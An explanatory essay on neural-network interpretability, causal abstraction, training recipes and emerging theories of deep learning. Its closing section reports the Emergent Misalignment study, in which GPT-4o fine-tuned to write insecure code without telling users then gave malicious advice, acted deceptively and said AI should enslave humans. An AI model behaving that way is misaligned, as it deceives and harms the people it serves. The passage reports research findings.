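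### A test for whether a network follows an algorithm

Causal abstraction is an attempt to make such claims precise. Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and specify a map from the network's activations to values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

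The usual test of whether a network follows an algorithm is to swap in activations from a run on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts. Trainers use the same kind of swap to make InterpBench networks follow a program.

In the three-unit network described earlier, unit P computes A + B from the inputs A and B, Q is 1 only when both inputs are on, and the output is P − 2Q, which counts as "on" when it is above a half. One proposed algorithm has two variables, "at least one input is on" and "both are on", and its output is on when the first is true and the second is false. The map treats the first variable as true when P is above zero and the second as true when Q is 1. With only A on, P is 1, Q is 0 and the output is 1. If we copy in Q = 1 from a run with both inputs on, the output becomes −1, which counts as off.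 The algorithm's output is also off, because "both are on" is now true. The network and the algorithm agree on every other swap too, so the algorithm passes.

A different algorithm also passes. It has a single variable, "exactly one input is on", which the output repeats. The map treats this variable as true when P is 1 and Q is 0, and as false otherwise. Copying both activations from another run always produces that run's answer, as the algorithm predicts. The two explanations can both be right, since one is a coarser version of the other. The problem is more serious when conflicting explanations all pass.

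### How many explanations can pass?

Davies and Khakzar call this problem the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common it is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the same function as the three-unit network.

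The researchers tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits that gave all the right answers when the rest of the network was removed, then for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logical operation such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be. They found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network that scored perfectly on the swapping test, including some for each algorithm.

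Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one map, and none had exactly one reading. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

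These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for realistic tasks. The function has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so an explanation has few cases to match. Most of the total also consists of readings of circuits, which did not have to pass the swapping test. When the researchers trained networks on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four, which suggests that fewer explanations fit a network that has learned more tasks. But the 159 maps passed the standard test, and nobody has shown that the problem goes away in large networks. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects it to should explain why.

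Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a different weakness, in the map. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which read a variable from weighted sums of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. They proved that without this limit, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different activations. A powerful enough map can then recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and set activations that make the rest of the network give the required output.

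They confirmed this with untrained language models with random weights. The task was to identify which person named in a sentence is the indirect object, as "Mary" is in "John gave Mary a drink". With flexible maps, these models reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. A perfect score with a flexible map is therefore not evidence that a network uses an algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

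Davies and Khakzar describe a similar worry about probes, small models that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. Their extreme case is a system in which a language model writes captions from an image network's activations. If we treated the language model as a probe, we might credit the image network with the ability to write, although nobody trained it to produce text.

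One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, noting that nobody has yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The addition network also fits this restriction, because each of its circles needs only two weighted sums, one for the cosine and one for the sine. But small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols have clearly non-linear representations, and researchers who use mainly linear tools may miss others. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

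However, the experiments suggest that a map's complexity is informative about the network. As a language model was trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. When a simple map works, the network must be doing more of the calculation itself.

Another reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that people who only want to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. This works as long as the explanations agree about the cases those people care about. But explanations that fit every tested input may still disagree about a new input or an edit to the weights, and then it matters which one is right.

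Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough for people who want a unique one, because simplicity did not single one out in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They suggest stricter tests that account for the whole network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. A more modest step would be to test rival algorithms routinely. Researchers usually propose only a few candidates by hand, so even a candidate with a perfect score may have untested rivals that fit equally well. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm because they tested the clock algorithm's predictions in a slightly different network and the predictions failed.

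### Proposals to organise research by level

Two groups have suggested that interpretability researchers use Marr's levels more deliberately. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Zhonghao He and colleagues ask researchers to refer to the levels when they design and discuss their studies. They also sort neuroscience methods by level. Psychophysics, which measures how responses depend on carefully controlled stimuli, belongs to the computational level. Decoding information from the activity of many neurons belongs to the algorithmic level, and manipulating circuits belongs to the implementational level. They accept that one study may not be able to cover all three levels.

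The main change would be that researchers say which kind of claim they are making. Had they done this for modular addition, it would have been easier to see that two networks could differ in their detailed operations and still share a general strategy. But labeling claims doesn't reduce the number of explanations that pass a test. Méloux and colleagues' conflicting explanations were all answers to the same question about the same network.

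In their 2024 proposal for "inner interpretability", Martina Vilas and colleagues ask researchers to build explanations that span several levels, test them as hypotheses in several ways, and look for features that stay the same across levels. They also want findings at one level to limit what researchers accept at another. McCracken and colleagues cite this advice and say their own work reflects it.

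The levels may be hard to keep apart, though. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so some explanations will have parts at both levels. For example, the finding that 433 neurons each follow a formula with a single frequency describes both a step in the procedure and the units that carry it out.

A limit at one level can be useful at another even if the border between them is vague. Constant attention made multiplication difficult for Zhong and colleagues' second network, so even before anyone examined its activations, there was reason to doubt that it used the clock. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight and activation in their networks, but thousands of explanations still passed their tests. To choose among these explanations, they would have needed stricter tests or other evidence, such as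 how the networks came to have those weights.

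## Is a network best understood through its architecture, objective and learning rule?

Nobody has found a complete and understandable explanation of how a network recognises photographs. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people should try to understand the training recipe instead.

### The argument

Lillicrap and Kording assume that people need a compact description to understand a system. They base this on experience so far, and allow that humans or other intelligent beings may one day find ways to reason about systems that have no such description.

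Training code meets this condition. It fills a few pages, students learn it in a course, and people who know it can adapt it to new problems.

The trained weights are different because they hold information about the world, much of which follows from no general rule. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. Nobody could work out any of these facts from the others, so a network would have to store each one. Lillicrap and Kording add that simplified systems usually perform poorly in complex domains. They infer that people can understand a capable network's recipe but perhaps not its trained weights.

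Lillicrap and Kording also appeal to what engineers do. Engineers look inside a network mostly to see whether training has stalled. By 2019 researchers had also removed units, made pictures of what units respond to, and searched for images that fool a network. Lillicrap and Kording think nobody familiar with these methods would say that they gave a good understanding of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, or AlphaGo, which plays Go. Someone with the training recipe could build a network for another task, but someone who had a trained image network and knew nothing about training could use it only for the task it already does.

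This is a good reason for engineers to study training recipes, but a doctor deciding whether to trust a particular network needs to know something else.

### Three rules and 255,168 games

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compactness with two games. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but they say a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. Nobody knows a compact way even to judge how good a position in Go is.

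The first number is correct. The shortest games end on the fifth move, when the first player completes one of the eight lines. That player can fill the line in 6 orders, and the opponent can place two marks in the other six squares in 6 × 5 = 30 ways, which makes 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440 games. Similar counts give 5,328 games of six moves, 47,952 of seven, 72,576 of eight and 127,872 of nine. The five counts add up to 255,168.

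Whether three rules are enough depends on who starts. The first player needs only two:

- Take the centre.
- Each time the opponent takes a corner, take the next square clockwise around the edge. Each time the opponent takes the middle of a side, take the next square anticlockwise.

The opponent then cannot complete a line through the centre. Each outer line contains a corner and a side square that the second rule pairs, and the opponent never gets both.

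The second player has a harder task, because following the three obvious rules can lose the game. Those rules are to complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, and otherwise take the centre, a corner or a side, in that order. Suppose the opponent starts in a corner, the player takes the centre, and the opponent takes the opposite corner. The player now takes a third corner, as the rules require. The opponent takes the last corner, which blocks the player's line and threatens two others, and the player can stop only one of them.

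A player could avoid this trap with an extra rule about double threats, or replace all the rules with a single one: never make a move that lets the opponent force a win. That rule is just as short for Go, but a Go player would have to search an astronomical number of continuations to follow it. Perfect play in Go therefore has a short description, but nobody has one that a player could use.

For Go, Lillicrap and Kording estimate about 10^1600 reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 possibilities each (100^800 = 10^1600). But 800 moves would be a very long game on a board with 361 points. A more typical 250 moves would give 10^500 games, which is still far too many to search.

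However, the number of possible games is a poor guide to how many rules a player needs. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 6,100, and whoever takes the last match wins. This game can be played in more than 10^1600 ways, yet the second player can always win by leaving a multiple of four. Better evidence that Go is hard to condense is that people have tried to do it in books and failed. Lillicrap and Kording think that Go's rules have a long tail, so a player who had learned any short list of them would still improve considerably by learning the rest.

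### How small can an image network become?

Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 weights, or adjustable numbers. AlexNet, one such network, has about 60 million, 600 times as many. Evidently, a large network doesn't need most of its weights to recognize objects. But nobody can understand the compressed networks either, or even networks that only classify handwritten digits.

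At four bytes each, 100,000 numbers take up 400 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a novel. People understand novels, so length alone can't make these networks unreadable. Unlike the words in a novel, most of the numbers in a network have no known meaning. The "intermediate language" that Lillicrap and Kording say is missing may still be possible, and people could use it to describe a working network or even write one directly.

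Their estimates of human knowledge are much looser. They cite a figure of roughly 30,000 object categories and suggest that people know more than a few bytes about each, possibly megabytes. The total would be 300 kilobytes at 10 bytes each, or 30 gigabytes at a megabyte each. People also seem to know more than a megabyte about their own language. These figures make it unlikely that a page of rules could replace a human mind, but they are little help in estimating how long an explanation of one would have to be.

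### Why a network is not like a gas

Many neuroscientists hope for a description between single cells and whole behaviour, and they find encouragement in physics. Nobody could list the state of every atom in a gas, but a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, predict very accurately what the gas will do.

Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison may be misleading. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas a brain cell may be unique and have a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth.

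If two atoms in a gas exchange velocities, the temperature stays the same, but exchanging the output unit's two weights in the three-unit network changes what the network computes. The output changes from P − 2Q to Q − 2P, so with one input on, it is −2 instead of 1.

But a system can have a short description even if its parts are not interchangeable. The neurons in the network that adds modulo 113 do different things, yet Nanda and colleagues described 433 of them with one kind of formula. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that addition is simple. They expect people to build good models where the relevant part of the world is simple, as it is for the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. But they deny that a compact model could recognise objects, because it would have no room for what all the objects look like.

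This argument applies to models that can replace the network, but an explanation doesn't have to replace it. Nobody can shorten a phone book much without losing numbers, but one sentence is enough to explain how it is arranged and how to find a name in it. A network could likewise hold a huge number of unrelated facts but store and retrieve them in a way that takes only a few pages to explain. Failure to find such an explanation so far doesn't prove that none exists. Lillicrap and Kording accept this, and suggest that people who think trained networks are impossible to understand should look for a proof.

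### A short recipe needs a great deal of data

The training recipe is short only if we leave out the training data. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. Its training set contained about 1.2 million photographs, scaled to 256 by 256 pixels. At three bytes of colour per pixel, each photograph takes up 196,608 bytes. Each label is one of 1,000 categories, so it takes up about 10 bits.

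| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Training code, at 100 lines of 50 characters | 5 kilobytes |
| Labels | 1.5 megabytes |
| Photographs | 236 gigabytes |
| Trained weights | 240 megabytes |

The code is about 48,000 times shorter than the weights, but the code and data needed to produce this particular network are together about 1,000 times longer than the weights. Even if image compression shrank the photographs to a tenth of their size, they would still be about 100 times the size of the weights.

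Lillicrap and Kording divide the description of a network into compact principles and data that nobody can compress, and they claim to understand only the principles. They point out that the AlexNet and AlphaGo papers do the same, since both give the source of the data and then document the architecture, objective and learning rule. They admit that reading out every image and label to someone would not give that person a meaningful grasp of the whole.

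They make the same distinction for brains, between nature and nurture. Human DNA contains at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, about three times the size of AlexNet's weights. They expect the part that matters for the brain to be far smaller, because much of human DNA is redundant and most of the roughly 20,000 genes probably hold no information specific to the brain. But they say nobody knows how much information non-coding DNA contributes.

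Naming the data makes a description short, but so does naming a file of weights. The real advantage of the data is that people can examine them, for example by looking through the photographs, counting the cats and noticing which animals are missing. In the pneumonia project, the dangerous advice about asthma came from the hospital's records, so no one could have foreseen it from the recipe alone, but someone who knew the records well might have.

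Go is an exception. The version of AlphaGo published in 2017 learned by playing against itself, so its training games came from the rules of Go and the training code. Even the random choices can come from a short program. The complete instructions for making this network are short, though carrying them out takes an enormous amount of computing. Yet Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody can explain how such a network chooses its moves. A complicated outside world can't be the reason, so their explanation of why trained networks are hard to understand is at best incomplete.

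### Poggio's earlier proposal

In 2012, Poggio came close to the same view when he added learning and evolution above Marr's levels. He was surprised that Marr's *Vision* did not cover how an animal learns its abilities or how a species evolves them. He wrote that one could even argue that a description of the learning algorithms and their built-in assumptions is deeper and more useful than a detailed account of what is learned. Engineers can train a machine to recognise objects without knowing which algorithm it ends up using.

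Poggio's theory of the visual cortex shows what an explanation at this level might look like. He estimated that a single object can produce at least 100 million distinguishable images, by multiplying more than 1,000 positions by 1,000 rotations in depth, 10 rotations in the image plane and 10 sizes. By comparison, people can probably distinguish no more than 100 to 1,000 types of dog. He inferred that changes in viewpoint are the main difficulty in learning to recognise things, and proposed that the visual cortex learns to discount them during development. An animal might then recognise an object after one example instead of 100 million. If the theory is right, it explains why the cortex processes images in successive stages, without describing what any particular animal has learned.

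Poggio saw that if people can train a machine without understanding what it learned, they can also evolve learning machines without understanding how those machines learn. Lillicrap and Kording stop at learning because they think its rules are already compact enough to understand. Poggio wrote that some researchers considered an account of learning a sufficient explanation, but that a full understanding required all the levels. He also expected deep learning networks to be "just a distraction", and he was badly wrong.

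Joel Leibo objected that he could not see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at the level of learning or evolution. Marr's three questions are all about a system as it is now, whereas an account of learning describes how it got that way. Nishihara instead suggested a separate set of Marr's levels for learning. This fits artificial networks better than Poggio's list because it separates the training algorithm from the algorithm the network learns.

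### A programme for neuroscience

Lillicrap and Kording wanted neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. For example, researchers who map connections could look for recurring patterns that genes probably specify, and pay less attention to exactly which neurons connect to each other. Those who disturb brain activity could target the signals that drive learning.

*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) had already proposed that the brain optimises many cost functions (objectives), which differ between regions and change during development. Later in 2019, Blake Richards and a large group that included Lillicrap and Kording developed this idea into a research programme in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*. They urged neuroscientists to study brains in terms of architecture, objective and learning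 rule, the same three components as a training recipe.

Engineers can look up an artificial network's architecture, objective and learning rule in its code, but neuroscientists have to infer the brain's. To infer an objective, they usually train an artificial network on a task they think the brain performs, then compare the network's activity with brain recordings. According to *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, it is still difficult to test rigorously which proposed function, if any, a real circuit carries out.

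Grid cells are one of the more encouraging cases. An animal can keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) describes several networks that developed a hexagonal grid when trained on path integration. An objective that rewarded only an efficient code for position also produced hexagonal patterns, but their axes pointed in different directions. Adding path integration lined them up, as in a real module of grid cells. This comes close to explaining why grid cells exist, which Pillow's example had left open. But researchers have not reported finding, in any of these trained networks, the mechanism that hand-built models use for path integration, which relies on cells that combine position with other information. The objective may be right even if the trained networks meet it through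 a different mechanism from the brain's.

Learning rules may be identifiable too. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) trained many artificial networks with different rules, then tested whether a classifier could identify each network's rule from summary statistics of its weights or activations. The classifier succeeded with either, even on architectures it had not seen. Activations were more reliable than weights when the data were noisy or covered only some of the units. Recordings of several hundred neurons during learning might therefore be enough to identify the brain's learning rule, although the brain may use one that was not among the candidates.

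Architecture has been harder to identify. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used the strategy of the microprocessor experiment, replacing the brain with artificial networks whose architecture they knew. They compared each target network with six candidates, one of which had the right architecture. They first used a common way to compare models with brains, predicting each unit of the target from a weighted sum of a candidate's activations. The right architecture usually scored best, but a wrong one did for several layers of three target networks. One target had no recurrent connections (loops that feed activity back), yet the best match for some of its layers was a network that has them. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain region might have concluded that it contained loops. A second common method measures how similar a system's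 responses to each pair of images are, then compares these similarities between systems. It always ranked the right architecture first, though some wrong ones came close.

### The data may matter more than the recipe

Comparisons with real brains have raised a different problem for the programme. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* compared 224 image models and found that models with very different architectures and objectives predicted brain activity almost equally well when other factors were the same. The training images, which are not one of the programme's three components, had the largest and most consistent effect on how well a model predicted brain activity.

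Two experiments kept the recipe fixed and changed the images. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* reports that AlexNet's last layers explained up to 12 percentage points more of the explainable variation in a high-level visual area when the network was trained on ecoset, a collection of images chosen to be closer to human experience. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one network from scratch on 10 million images each, one on photographs of the kind people take, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to the human brain during training, but the one trained on photographs of the kind people take ended up the most similar.

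In a separate comparison, Raugel and colleagues also found that increasing the number of weights from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised the average correlation with brain activity from 0.096 to 0.107. The effect was consistent but small for a network about 50 times larger.

These results may partly reflect the comparison methods. Han and colleagues showed that comparisons based on weighted sums can miss differences in architecture, and according to the 224-model comparison itself, the standard methods may be too flexible. It is therefore too early to conclude that the brain's architecture hardly matters. But a researcher who finds that a model resembles the brain can't assume that the model's architecture or objective is the reason.

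### What the recipe leaves open about one network

The same recipe can produce networks that do different things. In the three-unit network, suppose P and Q stay as they are and gradient descent adjusts only the output unit's two weights to reduce the squared error. The result depends on the answers in the training examples:

| The output should be 1 when | Learned output |
|---|---|
| exactly one input is on | P − 2Q |
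| at least one input is on | P − Q |
| both inputs are on | Q |

The architecture, objective and learning rule are the same in every row, so someone who knew only those could not tell which of the three jobs the network does.

The recipe and the data together don't fully determine the trained network, because training usually starts from random weights. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared 20 image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They broke each layer's activity into dimensions, each a combination of the layer's units, and tried to predict each dimension from the activations of the other networks. A dimension scored near 1 if the other networks shared it and near 0 if it was peculiar to one network. Most of the 36,596 dimensions scored near 0, and only a small share scored high.

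This count probably exaggerates the differences. It gives every dimension equal weight, but the shared ones tend to account for more of a network's activity, and some of the less shared ones may be left over from the random initialization, unchanged by training. The shared ones also seem more meaningful. In networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most widely shared dimensions of a late layer grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports, while the 100 least shared showed no clear order.

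Chen and Bonner found similar shared dimensions across 19 architectures and across nine networks with different objectives. When they reduced each network to its five or ten most widely shared dimensions, it resembled the brain as much as before, or slightly more. This is a difficulty for the view that a network is best understood through its recipe, because the shared dimensions depend little on the recipe's details and many of the others depend on chance. They do not claim that recipes are irrelevant, since some dimensions fell between these two groups and the networks still differed in how closely they resembled the brain. The networks were also all conventional and trained mostly on similar photographs.

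Knowing the recipe can still show that some algorithms are unlikely, as constant attention did for the clock algorithm. The objective also shows what training rewarded and which mistakes it did not penalize. But two networks that differ only in their random start have the same recipe, so the recipe can't explain why one of them mislabels a photograph that the other gets right. To find out whether a hospital's network would recommend sending asthma patients home, someone would have to test it on their records or look inside it.

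In principle, the code, the data and the random start fix the weights, so anyone with enough computing power could train the same network again and see what it does. By Gao and Ganguli's standard, that is only simulation. Lillicrap and Kording say that recipes support useful predictions. The most useful prediction would forecast what a network will learn from its data before anyone trains it, which theories of training try to do.

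## How much of what a network learns can a theory of training explain?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory that can predict important parts of training is taking shape. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that explain how forces move objects. In training, the weights move and the gradient of the loss acts as the force.

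Lillicrap and Kording considered the training recipe simple enough to understand. Simon and colleagues agree that nothing about it is hidden, but think its consequences are hard to work out because the architecture, data, objective and learning rule interact while huge numbers of weights change together. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* notes that this reverses the usual order in physics. Physicists found Newton's laws long before relativity, the deeper theory that Newton's laws approximate, whereas deep learning researchers already have the deepest laws and are looking for the simple approximations.

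### Five kinds of evidence

Simon and colleagues collect five kinds of evidence that such approximations exist, and compare each with a practice in physics.

| Evidence | Example from neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that theorists can solve exactly | Linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the system | Layers with infinitely many units | A gas with infinitely many particles |
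| Simple laws found by measurement | The loss falls as a power of network size, data or computing | Boyle's law |
| Training settings that people can study separately | A rule for choosing the learning rate of a wide network | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow will be turbulent |
| Behaviour that different systems share | Different image generators turn the same noise into nearly the same picture | Magnets and fluids that behave alike near a critical point |

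One of the measured laws concerns how sharply the loss curves. When gradient descent adjusted a weight of the three-unit network, the loss was (2 + *w*)², which has a curvature of 2. A step of a tenth of the slope multiplied the error by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. In general, a step of η times the slope multiplies the error by 1 − η × curvature. If the curvature is more than 2/η, the error changes sign and grows at every step. In the three-unit network, an η of 1.1 would multiply the error by −1.2.

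Researchers who trained image networks on the whole dataset at every step found that the largest curvature of the loss rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then stayed close to that value. Theorists can explain why it stops there. Once the weights start to oscillate, the oscillations push them towards flatter regions. Nobody can fully explain why the curvature rises.

This law is typical of learning mechanics. It is a precise claim about a network with millions of weights, but it doesn't describe what any of them does. The most useful results so far are of the same kind. When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider. Theorists found a way to scale the weights and learning rates that keeps the best value nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small, cheap network and use the same setting on a large one.

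The limits can also leave out how a network learns features, which is what people most want to know. If theorists make the layers infinitely wide in the most obvious way, each weight hardly moves during training, and they can calculate how well the network will do on new data. But its internal representations hardly change either, so it learns no new features. Another way of taking the limit lets features develop, though the mathematics is harder.

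### What learning mechanics does not try to explain

Simon and colleagues want a theory that explains only some of what a network does. They compare a complete theory to a map at the full resolution of the world, which would be as big as the world and of little use. They also expect their theory to fail for some small or handcrafted networks, and say that its quantities are too low-level to settle questions of meaning, such as whether a network represents a cat.

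They therefore compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Each could help the others. For example, interpretability researchers found the circles in the network that adds modulo 113, and theorists have since tried to explain why training produces such patterns. In return, theorists might show when researchers can safely assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, or that a circuit occupies only a few parts of the network.

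Simon and colleagues add that the three sciences roughly match Marr's levels, with physics at the implementation level and psychology at the computational level. The match is loose because learning mechanics is mainly about training, while interpretability is mainly about the trained network.

### A case that theorists can solve exactly

A linear network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, because the network never replaces negative sums with zero. A single layer could therefore compute the same thing as a linear network with any number of layers. But a multilayer linear network learns differently from a single layer, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for a network with two layers of weights.

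They divided the training data into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with the pattern in the outputs that accompanies it, and its strength *s* measures how strongly the two are related. In a table of living things and their properties, the mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the one that separates robins from canaries, because animals and plants differ in many more properties.

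If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode develops independently, as if it had its own chain of two weights. Weight *a* carries the pattern into the middle layer and weight *b* carries it out again. The chain multiplies the pattern by *ab*, and the correct multiplier is *s*. With a loss of (s − ab)²/2, gradient descent in very small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

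τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where *t* is training time and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight, so while both are tiny, neither can grow fast. If they start out equal, they stay equal. Their product *u* = *ab* then changes at a rate of

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab) = 2u(s − u)

because *a*² and *b*² both equal *u*. The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off at *s*.

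The equation is easy to use if we follow *u*/(*s* − *u*), the ratio of what the network has learned to what it still has to learn. This ratio doubles about every 0.35τ/*s* and equals 1 when the network has learned half of the mode. Suppose *u* starts at one millionth.

| | s = 10 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one doubling | 0.035τ | 0.35τ |
| Doublings needed to learn half the mode | 23.3 | 19.9 |
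| Time needed to learn half the mode | 0.81τ | 6.9τ |
| Share learned by time 2τ | almost 100% | 0.005% |

The strong mode doubles ten times as fast but needs a few more doublings, so it reaches its halfway point 8.6 times sooner. Those extra doublings matter less when the starting weights are smaller, and the ratio of the learning times gets closer to ten. Saxe and colleagues therefore describe learning time as inversely proportional to strength, apart from a weak logarithmic correction.

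The network learns modes in order of strength because it has a second layer. In a network with only one layer, the weight *w* for a mode of strength *s* follows τ dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, *w* gets halfway to *s* in 0.69τ whatever the value of *s*, so the network learns weak and strong modes at the same pace.

The formula also explains why a network may seem to make no progress and then improve suddenly. The network takes 5.8τ to learn the first tenth of the mode with *s* = 1, but only another 2.2τ to reach nine tenths. And the formula shows that a small network never learns the weaker modes. If the middle layer has five units, the network learns only the five strongest.

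Without training the network, someone could calculate the strengths of the modes from the data and predict the order in which the network will learn them, which is what Gao and Ganguli asked of an explanation.

### What carries over to other networks

A linear network can't compute even XOR, the three-unit network's task. If it outputs 0 with both inputs off and 1 with only one on, it must output 2 with both on, but the correct output is 0. The theory's predictions about useful networks therefore need separate evidence.

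Saxe and colleagues generated 32 items with 1,000 features from a branching family tree, and trained both a linear network and one with a non-linear step in the middle. The formula approximated both networks' learning curves reasonably well, although they warned that the agreement probably depended on the problem. Psychologists had earlier used non-linear networks to model how young children learn broad categories before narrow ones. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, reports that linear networks reproduce much of this development qualitatively. Simon and colleagues also cite several studies in which non-linear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones.

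The solved case may also help explain the smooth power laws that researchers see in large networks. According to one view described in *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps, each shaped like the S-curve above. Suppose that the modes have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The network then takes about ten times as long to learn the tenth mode as the first. The remaining loss depends on the squares of the strengths of the modes it hasn't learned, which add up to 0.095 after ten modes and 0.049 after twenty. Doubling the training time therefore roughly halves the loss. If the strengths fell faster, as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, doubling the time would cut the loss to about a third.

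In this toy version, the power law's exponent comes entirely from the data. Simon and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict the exponents for real networks from the data and the architecture. They treat doing so as a decisive test for any theory of scaling.

Theorists have begun to solve non-linear cases too. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses modules that are linear networks to build a theory of networks that replace negative sums with zero. In *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, Mainali (2026) works through a model by Rubin and collaborators in which the right answer depends on one direction in the inputs. At first the weights of the hidden units are spread equally across all directions. At a sharp transition, some of them line up with the useful direction. The calculation describes a network learning a feature, but Mainali says there is still no general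 theory of which features a non-linear network will learn.

### Following a network's structure as it forms

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes developmental interpretability as the study of the training process itself, including questions such as which stages come before a mechanism forms. The field's main mathematical tool is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe models in which many settings of the weights do the same thing.

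The two-weight chain is such a model. Doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the output unchanged, so the best settings form a curve rather than a single point. The theory measures this freedom by how much of the surrounding space has a loss within a small amount ε of the minimum. Around the curve, that region is a thin strip whose area shrinks in proportion to ε^½. The exponent, ½, is called the local learning coefficient. If the data fixed both weights exactly, the region would be a small ellipse whose area shrinks in proportion to ε, and the coefficient would be 1. A lower coefficient means that the weights have more room to move without changing what the network does.

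Researchers have used changes in this coefficient to identify stages of learning in small networks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests whether the geometry also shows where and when a mechanism forms in a larger network. The paper uses Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers released 154 versions saved during training. The task, predicting the next closing bracket in a nested sequence such as ( [ ] ), has a known algorithm.

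They first identified a five-stage circuit for the task using only interventions. Then they measured how sharply the loss curved around the weights of each of the model's 144 components, in every saved version of the model. If the geometry reflects the mechanism, a component should become more tightly constrained as the model depends on it more.

Between neighbouring versions of the model, changes in curvature partly tracked changes in the effect of removing a component. The median rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 means perfect agreement about the order and 0 means none. But this correlation largely reflected a trend shared by the whole model, so curvature was a poor guide to which component was changing. Two other geometric measures were more specific. One, a count of constrained directions, tracked causal changes across all the components but did not track the growth of a circuit component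 that had already formed.

Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard way of estimating the coefficient, which moves the weights at random and averages the loss. With the usual settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained network. Their own method stays within a region where the predictions hold. Even so, they say that the geometry alone is not enough to identify which computation has changed. They knew that brackets were involved here because they had chosen the task.

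The theory may be more useful for steering training. *Patterning* (2026) describes a small network that could learn either of two algorithms for checking whether brackets balance. The researchers selected which one it learned by using the local learning coefficient to help choose the training data. If this worked in large models, engineers could choose between networks that give the same answers by different methods. But the mathematics describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the network's parameters, and its match with gradient descent is still a hypothesis with some experimental support.

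### Lessons that spread

Nobody can foresee much about how a large language model will behave from its training data. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further on a smaller set of examples) to write insecure code without telling the user. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that the model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

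*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey. The training examples contained code and nothing about enslaving anyone, so reading them was not enough to predict it.

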